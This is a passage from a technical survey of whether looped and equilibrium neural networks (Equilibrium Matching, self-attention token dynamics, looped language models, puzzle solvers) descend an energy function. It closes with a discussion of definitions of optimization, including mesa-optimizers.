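Wang and Du (2025), in *Equilibrium Matching*, train the network on mixtures of an image x and Gaussian noise ε:

z = γx + (1 − γ)ε,

with γ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The network F receives z but not γ. Training minimizes the squared difference between F(z) and the target c(γ)(ε − x), which points from the image towards the noise. The factor c(γ) is zero at γ = 1, so the target vanishes at clean images. By default, c is 4 up to γ = 0.8 and then falls linearly to zero. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise and repeats

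z ← z − ηF(z).

In the earlier notation, the residual is r(z) = ηF(z). On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the largest model reached an FID of 1.90, compared with 2.06 for a comparable model trained by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Because F does not depend on time, the sampler can stop as soon as F is small. In a smaller model, this cut the computation to 40% of the full amount and raised the FID only from 32.85 to 33.79.

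The simplest schedule, c(γ) = 1 − γ, connects the method to the previous section. The target is then (1 − γ)(ε − x) = z − x, so the best possible F(z) is z minus the average clean image given z. This is the residual of a denoiser that must infer the noise level from z.

Whether real images are resting points of the ideal field depends on whether the data are a finite training set or a continuous distribution. For a finite training set, Wang and Du prove that the field is zero at every training image. They also argue that no other resting point is stable, given the simple schedule and a condition on how the training images are spread out. A network that reached this optimum could only reproduce its training images, so a network can create new images only if its fit is imperfect. For a continuous distribution, Querol and colleagues show that the ideal field need not be zero at real images,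 because a state that looks like one clean image may also be a noisy version of another, and the field averages over both possibilities.

Wang and Du tested whether their trained field has an energy, using 256 pairs of probe vectors at 64 states for each of five noise levels. The asymmetry of the Jacobian stayed below 0.0004 and the curl, a measure of local rotation, stayed below 0.003. They conclude that the field is approximately conservative. However, they call the asymmetry "raw", give no formula for either figure and do not divide by the size of the Jacobian, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone how strong the rotation is relative to the rest of the field.

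A rough estimate suggests that the field's rotation is weak on average. The state has 4,096 coordinates because the model works on a compressed version of each image. At pure noise, the ideal Jacobian is about four times the identity matrix. A purely rotational field with a Jacobian of that size would score about 0.1 with probes of length one, or about 400 with standard normal probes. Wang and Du measured 0.0003 at this noise level, which is small compared with either value.

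Wang and Du also trained networks that output an energy explicitly and use its gradient as F. The FID worsened from 57.5 to 73.4 or 75.5, depending on how the network defined the energy. Starting from a trained unrestricted network reduced the FID to 63.9. They attribute the worse FID to the difficulty of training through a second derivative. *Generative Associative Memory via Equilibrium Matching* (2026) uses the same training target and computes the energy with the Energy Transformer, so the field is conservative by construction.

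### Why the best field need not be a gradient

Querol and colleagues propose another reason for the loss, namely that the best possible field may not be a gradient. If the network were given γ, its ideal output would be a gradient, by Tweedie's formula. Since it isn't given γ, minimizing the squared error makes it average the targets for all values of γ that could have produced z, weighted by their probability given z.

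Two levels are enough to show what this does. Let g_a and g_b be their ideal targets, and let p(z) be the probability of level a given z. The best field is

F = p g_a + (1 − p) g_b,

and differentiating it gives

J_F = p J_a + (1 − p) J_b + (g_a − g_b)(∇p)ᵀ,

where J_a and J_b are the Jacobians of the two targets. They are symmetric because the targets are gradients. The last term arises because moving z also changes the weights. It is symmetric only if g_a − g_b and ∇p are parallel or one of them is zero. With more than two levels there are more such terms, and they can also cancel.

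In an example from Querol and colleagues, the data have two independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero and variances 0.1 and 3. We can simplify this example by using c(γ) = 1 − γ and allowing only two equally likely levels, γ = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| | Pure noise, γ = 0 | Half noise, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of z₁ | 1 | 0.275 |
| Variance of z₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Best estimate of x | (0, 0) | (0.18z₁, 1.5z₂) |
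| Ideal target | (z₁, z₂) | (0.82z₁, −0.5z₂) |

Each target is the gradient of a quadratic function. The distribution of z₂ is the same at both noise levels, so its value doesn't help identify the noise level, but a large z₁ makes pure noise more likely. Changing z₁ therefore shifts the weights and changes the output for unit 2, while changing z₂ has no effect on the output for unit 1. At z = (0.5, 1), the derivative of unit 2's output with respect to z₁ is 0.48, and the derivative of unit 1's output with respect to z₂ is 0. These derivatives would be equal for a gradient, so the average of the targets is not a gradient.

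Querol and colleagues computed the ratio of the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian to the symmetric part at the same state, with all levels from 0 to 1 equally likely. The ratio was 0.21 for the simple schedule and 0.28 for Wang and Du's default, compared with 0.8 for the spiralling map. The asymmetry disappears if the two variances are equal, so its size depends on the data. Wherever the ideal field is asymmetric on the training inputs, the gradient of an energy cannot match it, no matter how large the network is or how long it is trained.

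This result and Wang and Du's measurement can both be right about images. Querol and colleagues derive a property of the ideal field and did not measure the asymmetry of their image models, while Wang and Du measured a trained network. The noise level of a large noisy image can usually be estimated quite precisely from the image itself. If it could be determined exactly, the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian would lie in a single plane of the 4,096-dimensional state. It would hardly register in an average over random probes, like the rotation of two spiralling units in a network of 1,000. The measured field may thus be nearly conservative on average even if no energy fits the target exactly.

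### An energy with a learned gain

Querol and colleagues' remedy, Conformal Equilibrium Matching, keeps an explicit energy but multiplies its gradient by a positive number that the network also learns:

F(z) = m(z)∇E(z).

This field is a gradient under another metric, so E falls along the continuous flow. The number m(z), called the gain, varies the field's strength without changing its direction.

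Ordinary denoising with an unknown noise level leads to exactly this form. Let z = x + σε with σ unknown, and let p_σ be the density of z for a given σ. By Tweedie's formula, the ideal residual for a known σ is −σ²∇p_σ/p_σ. The probability of σ given z is proportional to p_σ(z), which cancels the denominator, so the average over σ is

−∇S(z)/q(z),

where q(z) is the average of p_σ(z) over all noise levels and S(z) is the average of σ²p_σ(z). This equals m∇E with E = −ln S and m = S/q. The gain is then the expected noise variance given z, so it should become small as the image becomes clean. Equilibrium Matching also shrinks the image by the factor γ when it adds noise, and for that mixture a single gain is not always enough.

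The next table compares the FID of the three kinds of field. The larger of the two ImageNet models uses more computation because it divides each image into four times as many patches. All results come from one training run per model.

| Field | ImageNet, smaller | ImageNet, larger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 59.0 | 33.2 | 3.85 | 4.70 |
| Energy gradient | 60.2 | 44.9 | 8.20 | 11.43 |
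| Energy gradient times gain | 46.1 | 34.7 | 5.32 | 7.37 |

Adding the gain improved on the pure gradient every time. It also beat the unrestricted field in the smaller ImageNet model, but asymmetry can't explain that result, because an unrestricted field can represent anything that the product of the gain and ∇E can. The extra backward pass that ∇E requires may have helped. Each training step took about three times as long.

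The step size explains much of why the pure gradient did worse on ImageNet. With smaller steps than the default, its FID fell to 51.2 at the smaller model size and 33.9 at the larger. The model with a gain reached 45.9 and 34.7 at its own best step sizes, so the pure gradient was slightly ahead at the larger size. This weakens the case that the pure gradient's images were worse because it cannot rotate. But the pure gradient worked well only in a narrow range of step sizes. Between half and twice the default, its FID varied by 43.6 points at the smaller size and 51.1 at the larger, while neither of the other fields varied by more than 2.3. Large steps carried the pure gradient's samples past the real images.

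### Slowing down without reaching a minimum

The model with a gain slows down near real images, but its energy gradient ∇E does not shrink there. Querol and colleagues followed 256 samples from noise through 250 updates. The size of ∇E per coordinate rose from about 2.6 to 4.5 and then stayed level. The gain fell from about 1.5 to 0.015, starting abruptly near update 70, when the samples reached the median energy of real images. Running the same trained model with ∇E alone raised the FID from 46.1 to 149.3 and oversaturated the images.

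A plot of such a run would show falling energy and shrinking updates, as in successful minimization, even though the energy has no minimum where the samples slow down. Since m is always positive, F is zero only where ∇E is zero, so the finished images are not fixed points. The iteration passes through them very slowly, and with enough further updates the samples move beyond the median energy of real images and get worse.

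As Querol and colleagues point out, the experiment without the gain cannot show whether the gain improves the energy during training or only slows the sampler afterwards, because removing the gain also removes the shrinking steps. The result also depends on how training happened to divide the field between m and ∇E. For any function h with positive slope, replacing E with h(E) and m with m/h′(E) leaves every update unchanged, but it can move some of the shrinkage from the gain into the gradient. The longer runs are better evidence because h preserves the order of the energies, so samples that fall below the energy of a typical real image under E also do so under h(E).

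A separate test supports the same conclusion. Querol and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 and used the energy to distinguish its test photographs from other images. A photograph had a higher energy than an image of a single uniform colour in about 70% of comparisons, both with and without a gain. Wang and Du had reported perfect detection of such images by their energy, but Querol and colleagues could not reproduce that score. The gain was a better detector, as it was higher for the uniform image in 98% of comparisons in one network and 84% in another.

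## Repeated self-attention and looped language models

The state of a looped transformer consists of many tokens, and self-attention moves each token in response to the others. Mathematicians have found an energy for a simplified version of this motion under strict conditions on the weights, as well as weights for which no energy can exist. Trained looped models do not meet the strict conditions, so researchers have to measure how these models behave.

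### Tokens moving on a sphere

Kuehn and Yoon (2026), in *Spectral Selection in Symmetric Self-Attention Dynamics*, derive the simplified model from an ordinary transformer layer. They leave out the feedforward part and replace the normalization with a rescaling of every token to length one. The state is then a list of unit vectors z₁, …, zₙ. Token i gives token j the attention weight

pᵢⱼ = exp(β zᵢᵀSzⱼ)/Zᵢ,

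where Zᵢ is the sum of these exponentials over all j. The score matrix S combines the query and key matrices (S = QᵀK), and a larger β concentrates attention on the highest scores. The attention output is

aᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼVzⱼ,

where V is the value matrix. (In this section V does not stand for a Lyapunov function.) The layer adds h times this output to the token and rescales the result:

zᵢ ← (zᵢ + haᵢ)/‖zᵢ + haᵢ‖.

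When h is small, the rescaling cancels the part of aᵢ that points along zᵢ, and the token slides along the sphere with velocity

żᵢ = aᵢ − (zᵢ·aᵢ)zᵢ.

Borjan Geshkovski, Cyril Letrouit and colleagues showed in *A mathematical perspective on transformers* (2025) that this flow has an energy if the score matrix equals the value matrix and is symmetric. The energy is

E(z) = −(1/2β) Σᵢⱼ exp(β zᵢᵀVzⱼ).

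Most papers omit the minus sign and describe the flow as climbing. Each token appears in E both as a query and as a key. Because V is symmetric, the two contributions to the slope are equal, and the derivative of E with respect to zᵢ is −Zᵢaᵢ. Since żᵢ is the part of aᵢ along the sphere, E falls at the rate

Σᵢ Zᵢ‖żᵢ‖².

This is generally not ordinary gradient descent, because token i moves at 1/Zᵢ times the slope of E and the Zᵢ differ between tokens. The metric claim holds with a metric that weights the motion of token i by Zᵢ. The claim is informative here because anyone can compute both E and this metric without knowing where the tokens will end up.

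For two tokens on a circle separated by an angle δ, with β = 1 and both matrices equal to the identity, E = −(e + e^cos δ). The tokens attract each other, and E falls from −3.72 when they are at right angles to −5.44 when they coincide. If both matrices are minus the identity, the tokens repel each other and end up on opposite sides of the circle. Kuehn and Yoon prove more general versions of both outcomes. If V has a positive eigenvalue larger in magnitude than all the others, tokens that start within a suitable cone all line up with its eigenvector. If all eigenvalues of V are negative, two tokens typically end up at opposite ends of the eigenvector of the most negative eigenvalue.

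When V is the identity, E is lowest when all tokens are identical, which would erase every difference between the words of a sentence. Kuehn and Yoon review results showing that, when attention is sharp, tokens can first form several clusters that last for an exponentially long time. A run would therefore be most useful well before it reached the minimum. When V is the identity, tokens that start in the same open hemisphere gather at one point whatever the query and key matrices are, so clustering is not evidence that the tokens are minimizing E.

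The conditions on the weights are strict. For tokens with d coordinates, S and V together contain 2d² free parameters, while a single symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2, or about a quarter as many. Ordinary training does not push the weights towards this smaller set.

### Several heads

Transformers run several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and add their outputs. One candidate energy is the sum of the heads' energies. Apart from its sign, the slope of this sum at token i is the sum of Zᵢaᵢ over the heads. But each head normalizes its own weights, which removes the factor Zᵢ, so the token follows the sum of aᵢ instead, which can point in the opposite direction.

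Suppose that two tokens are 60 degrees apart and β = 1. Both matrices are the identity in one head and minus the identity in the other. The first head pulls the tokens together with a weight of 0.38, and the second pushes them apart with a weight of 0.62, so they separate. Before normalization these weights are 1.65 and 0.61, so the summed energy would fall if the tokens moved closer. As they separate, it rises from −5.34 to −5.09 at a right angle, then falls to −6.17 when they are opposite each other. The example rules out only the summed energy as an objective, because the cosine of the angle between the tokens falls throughout and could serve as one instead.

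*Gradient Flow Structure and Quantitative Dynamics of Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Pendharkar, 2026) removes the conflict by changing the normalization. The summed energy then falls for any number of heads, if each head's score matrix is symmetric and equal to its value matrix. This works if attention uses the raw exponentials or if all heads divide by one shared total, but standard attention does neither. An individual head's energy can still rise while the sum falls.

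Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, keep a separate normalizer for each head. They require the heads to work in mutually orthogonal directions, so that no head can oppose another. Their theorem does not cover the rescaling to the sphere. Pendharkar explains that this rescaling removes the part of each output that points along the token, which makes the heads interact again even when their directions are orthogonal.

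Tomihari and Karakida also allow an asymmetric score matrix, as long as its antisymmetric part adds nothing to the score of any pair of vectors in the span of the starting tokens. With one head, if the starting tokens span all dimensions, the matrix must be symmetric. With several heads, their conditions can hold only if the tokens start in a special subspace with at most half the dimensions.

| Result (all in continuous time) | Condition on each head | Further requirements |
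|---|---|---|
| Geshkovski and colleagues | Score matrix symmetric and equal to the value matrix | One head |
| Tomihari and Karakida, one head | Value matrix equal to the symmetric part of the score matrix | Antisymmetric part without effect on the tokens |
| Tomihari and Karakida, several heads | As for one head | Orthogonal heads, no rescaling to the sphere |
| Pendharkar | Score matrix symmetric and equal to the value matrix | No normalizer, or one that all heads share |

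None of these results includes the feedforward part of a transformer layer. *YuriiFormer* (Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2026) treats it as a step on a second energy that acts on each token separately. In this account, learned matrices then modify both the attention step and the feedforward step. An unrestricted matrix can turn a downhill step uphill, so a transformer described this way need not lower the sum of the two energies. Zimin and colleagues do not regard transformers as consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy, because learned value matrices can attract or repel. The analogy with optimization led them to add momentum between layers, which lowered the loss on two text collections. This result supports momentum as a design choice, and momentum would be useful even if the layers followed no energy.

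### Tokens that circle forever

Mireles James shows how badly the energy can fail when the value matrix is unrestricted. Suppose that all tokens coincide at a point z in the plane. Every attention output is then Vz, whatever the attention weights, so the tokens stay together. Let

V = [[1, −1], [1, 1]].

At z = (cos φ, sin φ), the output Vz is z plus the vector (−sin φ, cos φ). The z component points along the token, so it does not move the token around the circle. The other component is a unit vector pointing anticlockwise along the circle, so φ grows at rate one and the tokens return to their starting point after time 2π. This cycle rules out a strict Lyapunov function. The argument does not depend on the score matrix or β.

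The eigenvalues of this V are 1 ± i. For a value matrix with eigenvalues a ± iκ, Mireles James finds a cycle with period 2π/κ. If a is positive, the cycle attracts nearby states, and each round multiplies small differences between the tokens by e^(−2πa/κ). In the example this factor is about 0.002, so tokens that start close together nearly coincide after one round and then move around the cycle together.

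The same argument works in higher dimensions. If V has a complex pair of eigenvalues, it maps some plane into itself, and tokens that share a point in that plane will circle within it. Large asymmetric matrices usually have such pairs. The cycle rules out a strict Lyapunov function on the whole state space, but typical runs may never come near the cycle, for instance if another eigenvalue has a larger real part.

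With separate updates of size h = 1, the tokens in the example turn by about 27 degrees each time. The residual has a constant length of 0.46 per token, and the iteration has no fixed point with all tokens together. An injected input can change this. Suppose that each update also adds the same vector c to every token's attention output. In continuous time, the shared angle then follows

φ̇ = 1 − ‖c‖ sin(φ − φ_c),

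where φ_c is the direction of c. If c is shorter than one, the tokens still circle, though unevenly. If its length is two, they can come to rest together 30 degrees ahead of the input's direction.

Tokens that do not coincide can behave in more complicated ways. Mireles James simulated three tokens with

V = [[−0.05, −2.3], [2.3, −0.05]] and S = [[−1.2, 0.4], [−0.8, −2.4]],

after a change of coordinates that puts the tokens on a circle. The negative real part makes the shared cycle repel nearby states. At β = 0.1 the tokens appear to move on a torus, combining two rhythms. At β = 0.55 some starting states lead to a repeating orbit with a period of about 13.8. At β = 1.25 the motion appears chaotic.

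The evidence for chaos is a positive Lyapunov exponent. Lyapunov exponents, which are different from Lyapunov functions, measure the average exponential rate at which neighbouring runs separate or approach each other. The largest exponent here is about 0.11, so a small difference between two runs doubles about every six units of time.

Mireles James also linked twenty such groups into a system of 60 tokens. The linked system had 26 exponents above 0.01, compared with 20 without the links. But when two groups shared one attention normalizer, a moderate link led to what looked like a repeating orbit instead of chaos, while the same setting with separate heads remained chaotic.

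The proof that the tokens circle is exact, but the evidence for chaos comes from simulation. Mireles James chose the matrices by hand, and the model has no feedforward layers or injected input. Its weights stay constant over time, which is unrealistic for an ordinary transformer but matches a looped one. Mireles James leaves open whether trained transformers behave this way.

### Sudoku with and without symmetry

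The main trained network that Tomihari and Karakida studied, ItrSA, repeats a single attention layer with eight heads and no feedforward part. Each update adds the encoded puzzle and the attention output to the state, normalizes every token and multiplies its coordinates by learned scales. They trained the network with 16 loops on sudokus with 31 to 42 given digits and tested it on harder ones with 17 to 34. They compared it with AKOrN, a network by Takeru Miyato and colleagues that splits each token into short unit vectors and also rotates these with learned antisymmetric matrices. Both networks solved more of the hard puzzles when they ran for more than 16 loops.

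Tomihari and Karakida measured Lyapunov exponents by multiplying the Jacobians of 16 successive updates on one randomly chosen puzzle. They varied the step size and the scale of the weights to obtain many data points. Only networks with normalization, whose exponents were close to zero, reached high accuracy. The largest exponent of the most accurate networks was about 0.1. At that rate, a small difference in the state grows about fivefold over 16 updates. Attention restricted to symmetric weights, which has an energy function in continuous time, had negative exponents and low accuracy.

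The symmetric networks' low accuracy may reflect their short training, which weakens this comparison. Full training was unstable, so Tomihari and Karakida trained them for one pass through the data, compared with 100 for the standard networks. The negative exponents do agree with the theory, since runs that descend to a stable minimum move closer together.

The growth measured over 16 updates could also be temporary because, as an earlier example showed, a map can increase the distance between states at first even though every run converges. Tomihari and Karakida therefore ran a trained ItrSA network for 128 loops, added a little noise to a copy of the state, and followed both states for 10,000 more loops. The distance between them grew exponentially at first, and the states kept jumping between two clusters.

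If this run never settles, the update has no continuous Lyapunov function. The normalization keeps the state bounded, so such a function would approach a limit along the run. It would equal that limit at every state the run keeps returning to, and also at the state one update later. But a Lyapunov function must decrease from the first of these states to the second unless the first is a fixed point.

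A network's output can be steady even if its state never converges. ItrSA uses the output module of AKOrN, which keeps only the lengths of learned combinations of the state's parts. Changes to the state that preserve these lengths do not affect the output.

Normalization helps to explain how the state can keep moving without growing. A pure rotation in continuous time preserves the state's length, but a discrete step along it, z ← (I + ηΩ)z with an antisymmetric matrix Ω, lengthens the state every time because the eigenvalues of I + ηΩ have the form 1 ± iηω. Tomihari and Karakida show that, if all the ω are equal, dividing by the new length brings the eigenvalues of the Jacobian to at most one in magnitude. Normalization removes only the growth and not the rotation, whereas damping can make an outward spiral converge to its centre.

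They then tested adding the symmetry conditions to training. One version of ItrSA required its value and output matrices to be orthogonal and penalized asymmetry in their product. It was less accurate than the ordinary network. Stronger penalties lowered both the average Lyapunov exponent and the accuracy, and imposing exact symmetry gave the lowest values of both. A version with a single head failed even on the easier puzzles.

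Tomihari and Karakida conclude that these results cast doubt on the energy-based view for practical purposes. The experiment does not quite isolate the effect of having an energy. The orthogonal matrices reduced accuracy even with the penalty set to zero. The single-head version also changed the number of heads, and ordinary networks with one or two heads did poorly too. The penalty covers only the sum over all heads and does not tie the value matrices to the scores, so a network can satisfy it and still have no known energy. The steady decline in accuracy under stronger penalties is better evidence, because the orthogonality constraint is the same throughout, and it suggests that asymmetric value matrices help on these puzzles.

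A different penalty, which pulls the largest singular value of each weight matrix towards one, improved both ItrSA and AKOrN. It limits how much a layer can stretch the state but allows any amount of rotation. The exponents looked similar in two other settings. On a small language-modelling task, ItrSA had a largest exponent of about 0.2 and a validation loss of 5.67, close to the 5.58 of a GPT-2 model. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 images showed the same pattern as the sudoku models.

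### A quantity that falls during inference

AKOrN has no proven energy, but Miyato and colleagues noticed a quantity that falls approximately during its runs. They also found that answers with lower values tend to be better. Let Y(z) be the sum of the encoded puzzle and the attention output. The pseudo-energy is

−z·Y(z),

which is low when the state points in the direction in which the update pushes it.

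AKOrN's pseudo-energy has nearly the same formula as the penalty in regularization by denoising, ½z·(z − f(z)). AKOrN keeps the length of z constant, so with Y in place of f, the pseudo-energy is twice that penalty minus a constant. For denoisers with an asymmetric Jacobian, the penalty's gradient was not the residual. The pseudo-energy has the same weakness, and researchers observe that it falls but cannot deduce this from the formula.

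Tomihari and Karakida explain the fall through the Jacobian J of the attention part. They found that the attention output stays close in direction to Jz throughout a run. Ignoring the encoded puzzle, the pseudo-energy is then about

−zᵀJz = −½zᵀ(J + Jᵀ)z.

The energy falls when the state turns towards eigenvectors of J + Jᵀ with large positive eigenvalues. In AKOrN's runs, the 2% of eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues came to account for nearly 40% of the state's squared length, compared with about 2% for a random state. Tomihari and Karakida compare this to power iteration.

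They also found that the curve looks similar when they replace J with a matrix built from the value matrices and the attention weights at the start of the run. The pseudo-energy is then roughly a fixed function for each puzzle and can be written down before the run, which makes it a better candidate for an objective than many others. Whether every update lowers it has to be tested by experiment.

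The formula also does not capture rotation, because the antisymmetric part of J cancels from zᵀJz. The tokens that circle under V = [[1, −1], [1, 1]] have z·Vz = 1 at every point of the circle, so their pseudo-energy would be constant, as it would be if they had come to rest.

### Which looped language models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four language models for up to 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems. After each loop, they measured how far each layer's state was from its state in the last loop.

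| Model | Input injection | Behaviour over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | yes | Settles quickly |
| Llama, converted to a looped model | yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae, 770 million parameters | yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | no | Keeps drifting |

In the models that settle, the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point, though a few end in other kinds of motion. To separate the effect of the design from that of training, Blayney and colleagues also looped 12-layer networks with random weights. None of the designs was stable without input injection, and adding it stabilized most of them, but not the one with Ouro's arrangement of normalization layers.

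In one unstable design, the first layer's state kept growing, so each update changed its direction less and less. The cosine similarity between the state and its approximate fixed point was therefore high, even though no fixed point existed. Cosine similarity is a common measure of convergence, but it is not enough on its own to show that a fixed point exists.

The loop in these models contains several layers with different weights, so a fixed point of the whole loop is usually not a fixed point of each layer. Suppose the loop applies layers B₁, B₂ and B₃ in that order and returns the state z to itself. Then B₁(z) is a fixed point of the loop that starts with B₂, and B₂(B₁(z)) is a fixed point of the loop that starts with B₃. These three states usually differ, so the state passes through the same cycle in every loop. Blayney and colleagues observed such cycles in the models that settle. The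 attention pattern of each layer also became constant from one loop to the next.

This kind of cycle does not rule out a Lyapunov function, unlike the circling tokens of Mireles James, because the update map f is the whole loop and the state returns to the same value after each full loop. But a proof that each step within the loop minimizes something would not show that the whole loop has an energy, as with the projections onto three sets.

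Language models seem to handle more loops than they were trained on better when their state settles. In earlier work cited by Blayney and colleagues, extra loops made Ouro's performance worse, while Huginn's stayed constant or improved. Blayney and colleagues tested the connection in small versions of Parcae, trained with at most 16 loops, by setting the factor ρ that carries the old state into the next loop. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the model predicted text less well beyond the trained range. With ρ = 0.25, the state and prediction quality stayed stable up to 128 loops.

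However, ItrSA, one of Tomihari and Karakida's sudoku networks, also gained from extra loops, even though at least one trained copy did not settle. Normalization kept its state bounded, whereas the unstable Parcae model's state grew. Staying within the range of states seen in training may therefore matter more than reaching a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues say it is still unclear whether settling is desirable or restrictive for reasoning.

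### Puzzle solvers that stop themselves

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two looped networks for puzzles, use nested loops. A separately trained part of each network determines when to stop, so a run can stop without having reached a fixed point. Movahedi and colleagues replaced this design with a single loop that monitors the residual, and their model outperformed the Tiny Recursive Model on hard sudokus with less computation.

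Their stopping rule allows for a residual that does not fall steadily. The program records the smallest residual so far. If several updates in a row fail to improve on it, the program shortens the step, and it does so again each time progress stalls. The run ends when the residual is small enough or the step is too short. A run that ends because the step is too short may still be some way from a fixed point.

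Repetition is guaranteed to converge if the factor that carries the state between loops is small enough to make the update a contraction. Movahedi and colleagues start training with a small factor but let it change, so the trained network need not satisfy this condition. They found that on some inputs the state stayed in a small region without converging. This fits the widening spiral that Daulbaev and colleagues found on one puzzle in the public version of the model.

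### Testing a language model for an energy

Distances between successive loops and plots of attention patterns can show that a language model settles, but not whether its update follows an energy. For models that do settle, the claim that some energy decreases as they loop is almost trivially true, as it is for any convergent map. The claim that the update is the gradient of an energy can be ruled out from the architecture alone. A gradient's Jacobian must be symmetric, but a language model's causal mask makes every block on one side of the loop Jacobian's diagonal zero, so the Jacobian can be symmetric only if no token influences any other.

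The metric claim could still be true, as it is for the sheared bowl, and testing it with eigenvalues requires much less computation when the model has a causal mask. The eigenvalues of the masked model's Jacobian are those of its diagonal blocks, and each block describes only how one token's state affects its own next state. For a thousand tokens of 1,000 numbers each, a researcher could examine a thousand matrices with 1,000 rows each instead of one matrix with a million rows. A complex pair of eigenvalues in any of these matrices at a fixed point would refute the metric claim there.

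Blayney and colleagues computed related quantities for a different purpose. For networks with random weights, they plotted the eigenvalues of the loop's Jacobian to check whether input injection brings them inside the unit circle. For trained models, they report the spectral radius of the matrix that carries the old state into the next loop, which ranges from 0.24 in Huginn to 0.52 in a converted OLMo-2. That matrix is only part of the Jacobian, because the attention and feedforward layers also depend on the state, and a spectral radius does not show whether the eigenvalues are real. The test is best suited to models that settle quickly, because a few dozen loops bring the state close enough to a fixed point to compute the blocks there.

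## From "it converges" to "it optimizes"

The argument that a network optimizes something because it converges has three premises:

1. The network's iteration settles at a fixed point.
2. Any iteration that settles lowers some function at every update.
3. Anything that lowers a function at every update is optimizing that function.

The first premise, that the iteration converges, has to be tested by measurement, since some looped language models settle and others drift. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad note that a trained transformer block need not be a contraction, even near a fixed point.

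The argument works only if "function" changes meaning between the second and third premises. The second premise is true under mild conditions if any function counts, including the number of updates left or the distance to an answer that one must already know. The third premise is plausible only for functions that mean something apart from the iteration, such as the length of a delivery route. For functions of that kind, the second premise may not hold. For example, projections onto three sets in turn settle into cycles that in general have no common objective.

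The argument from convergence to optimization still fails if we also require each update to be a gradient step. The program z ← (z + 7)/2 converges to 7 from every starting number, and each update is a gradient step on ¼(z − 7)². But this objective contains only the stored number 7. Whether the program "optimizes" depends on what the word requires beyond descending an objective.

### Two definitions of optimization

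*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar items for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does no searching, even though its designer optimized it. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier, but the classifier generally does no optimizing itself. A trained network that does run such a search is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

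Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimize. Arguably even a brick has one, since we can score whatever the brick does as 1 and everything else as 0. They consider such an objective uninteresting, for much the same reason that a countdown to the end of a run explains nothing about a network.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger contrasts this mechanistic definition with others, including one that Alex Flint proposed in 2020. Flint's definition considers only how a whole system evolves. An optimizing system moves towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so after disturbances. A program that computes √2 by repeated correction qualifies, because it still arrives at √2 if someone overwrites its current guess mid-run. A growing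 tree also qualifies, although no part of it does the optimizing. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not qualify, because nothing returns the water if it spills.

An equilibrium layer whose update is a contraction easily meets Flint's definition. For example, the spiralling map with an input, f(z) = Az + x, converges to the same point from every state. Flint's clause about disturbances adds no further requirement for a fixed map like this, because a displaced state is just another starting state. But the map does not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Each update only multiplies the state by a matrix and adds the input, without comparing candidates, and no part of the map stores a score.

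The choice of solver complicates this verdict. Anderson's method minimizes a blended residual at each step, so it does use an explicit criterion to search for a solution of z = f(z, x). A deep equilibrium model that uses this solver contains an optimizer, but a programmer wrote that optimizer, and its criterion is the same whatever the network has learned.

A system can also meet the first definition without the second. For example, a program might score every delivery route in a list and keep the best one so far. If someone overwrites the best score with an impossibly good one, the program rejects all later routes and never recovers.

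| System | Searches by a represented objective | Reaches its target despite disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | no | no |
| Spiralling map with an input | no | yes |
| Program that scores every route | yes | no, if the stored best score changes |
| Image restoration that checks its objective after each update | yes | yes, if the target is any stationary point |

Both definitions have problems. Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that push coherently towards an unsafe objective, but they concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Flint's definition is too broad. *Defining optimization*, an essay on such definitions, lists attractors among the difficult cases because most definitions would count any system that has one, however simple. Flint's definition therefore adds little information about a network that we already know converges.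 The definition from Hubinger and colleagues adds some, but applying it requires evidence about the network's internal computation.

### Optimizers that do not follow a gradient

The reverse inference, from the lack of an energy to the lack of optimization, fails too. Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method adds momentum to gradient descent by repeating a fraction of the previous step. To minimize ½z² with a step size of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9, it uses

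zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − 0.1zₖ + 0.9(zₖ − zₖ₋₁) = 1.8zₖ − 0.9zₖ₋₁.

The next number depends on the last two, so the state is the pair (zₖ, zₖ₋₁). The Jacobian of the update is

[[1.8, −0.9], [1, 0]],

which is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues are 0.9 ± 0.3i. By the earlier tests, the update is not a gradient step on any function of the pair, and near the minimum no smooth energy and continuous metric can describe it either. Yet its designer derived it from the objective ½z², and it converges to the minimum of that objective from every starting state.

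The objective itself does not fall steadily. A run that starts at rest at z = 1 reaches −0.03 after five updates, almost exactly the minimum, and then overshoots to −0.60 by the ninth. The lecture notes *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) state that heavy ball is in general not a descent method. What does fall at every update is

0.1z² + 0.9v²,

where v = zₖ − zₖ₋₁ is the latest step. This is the height of the ball plus its energy of motion, in suitable units, and each update reduces it by exactly 10%. After five updates nearly all of it is motion, so the ball cannot stop at the bottom. *An Accelerated Lyapunov Function for Polyak's Heavy-Ball on Convex Quadratics* (2023) constructs a similar function for all convex quadratic objectives, including those with flat directions.

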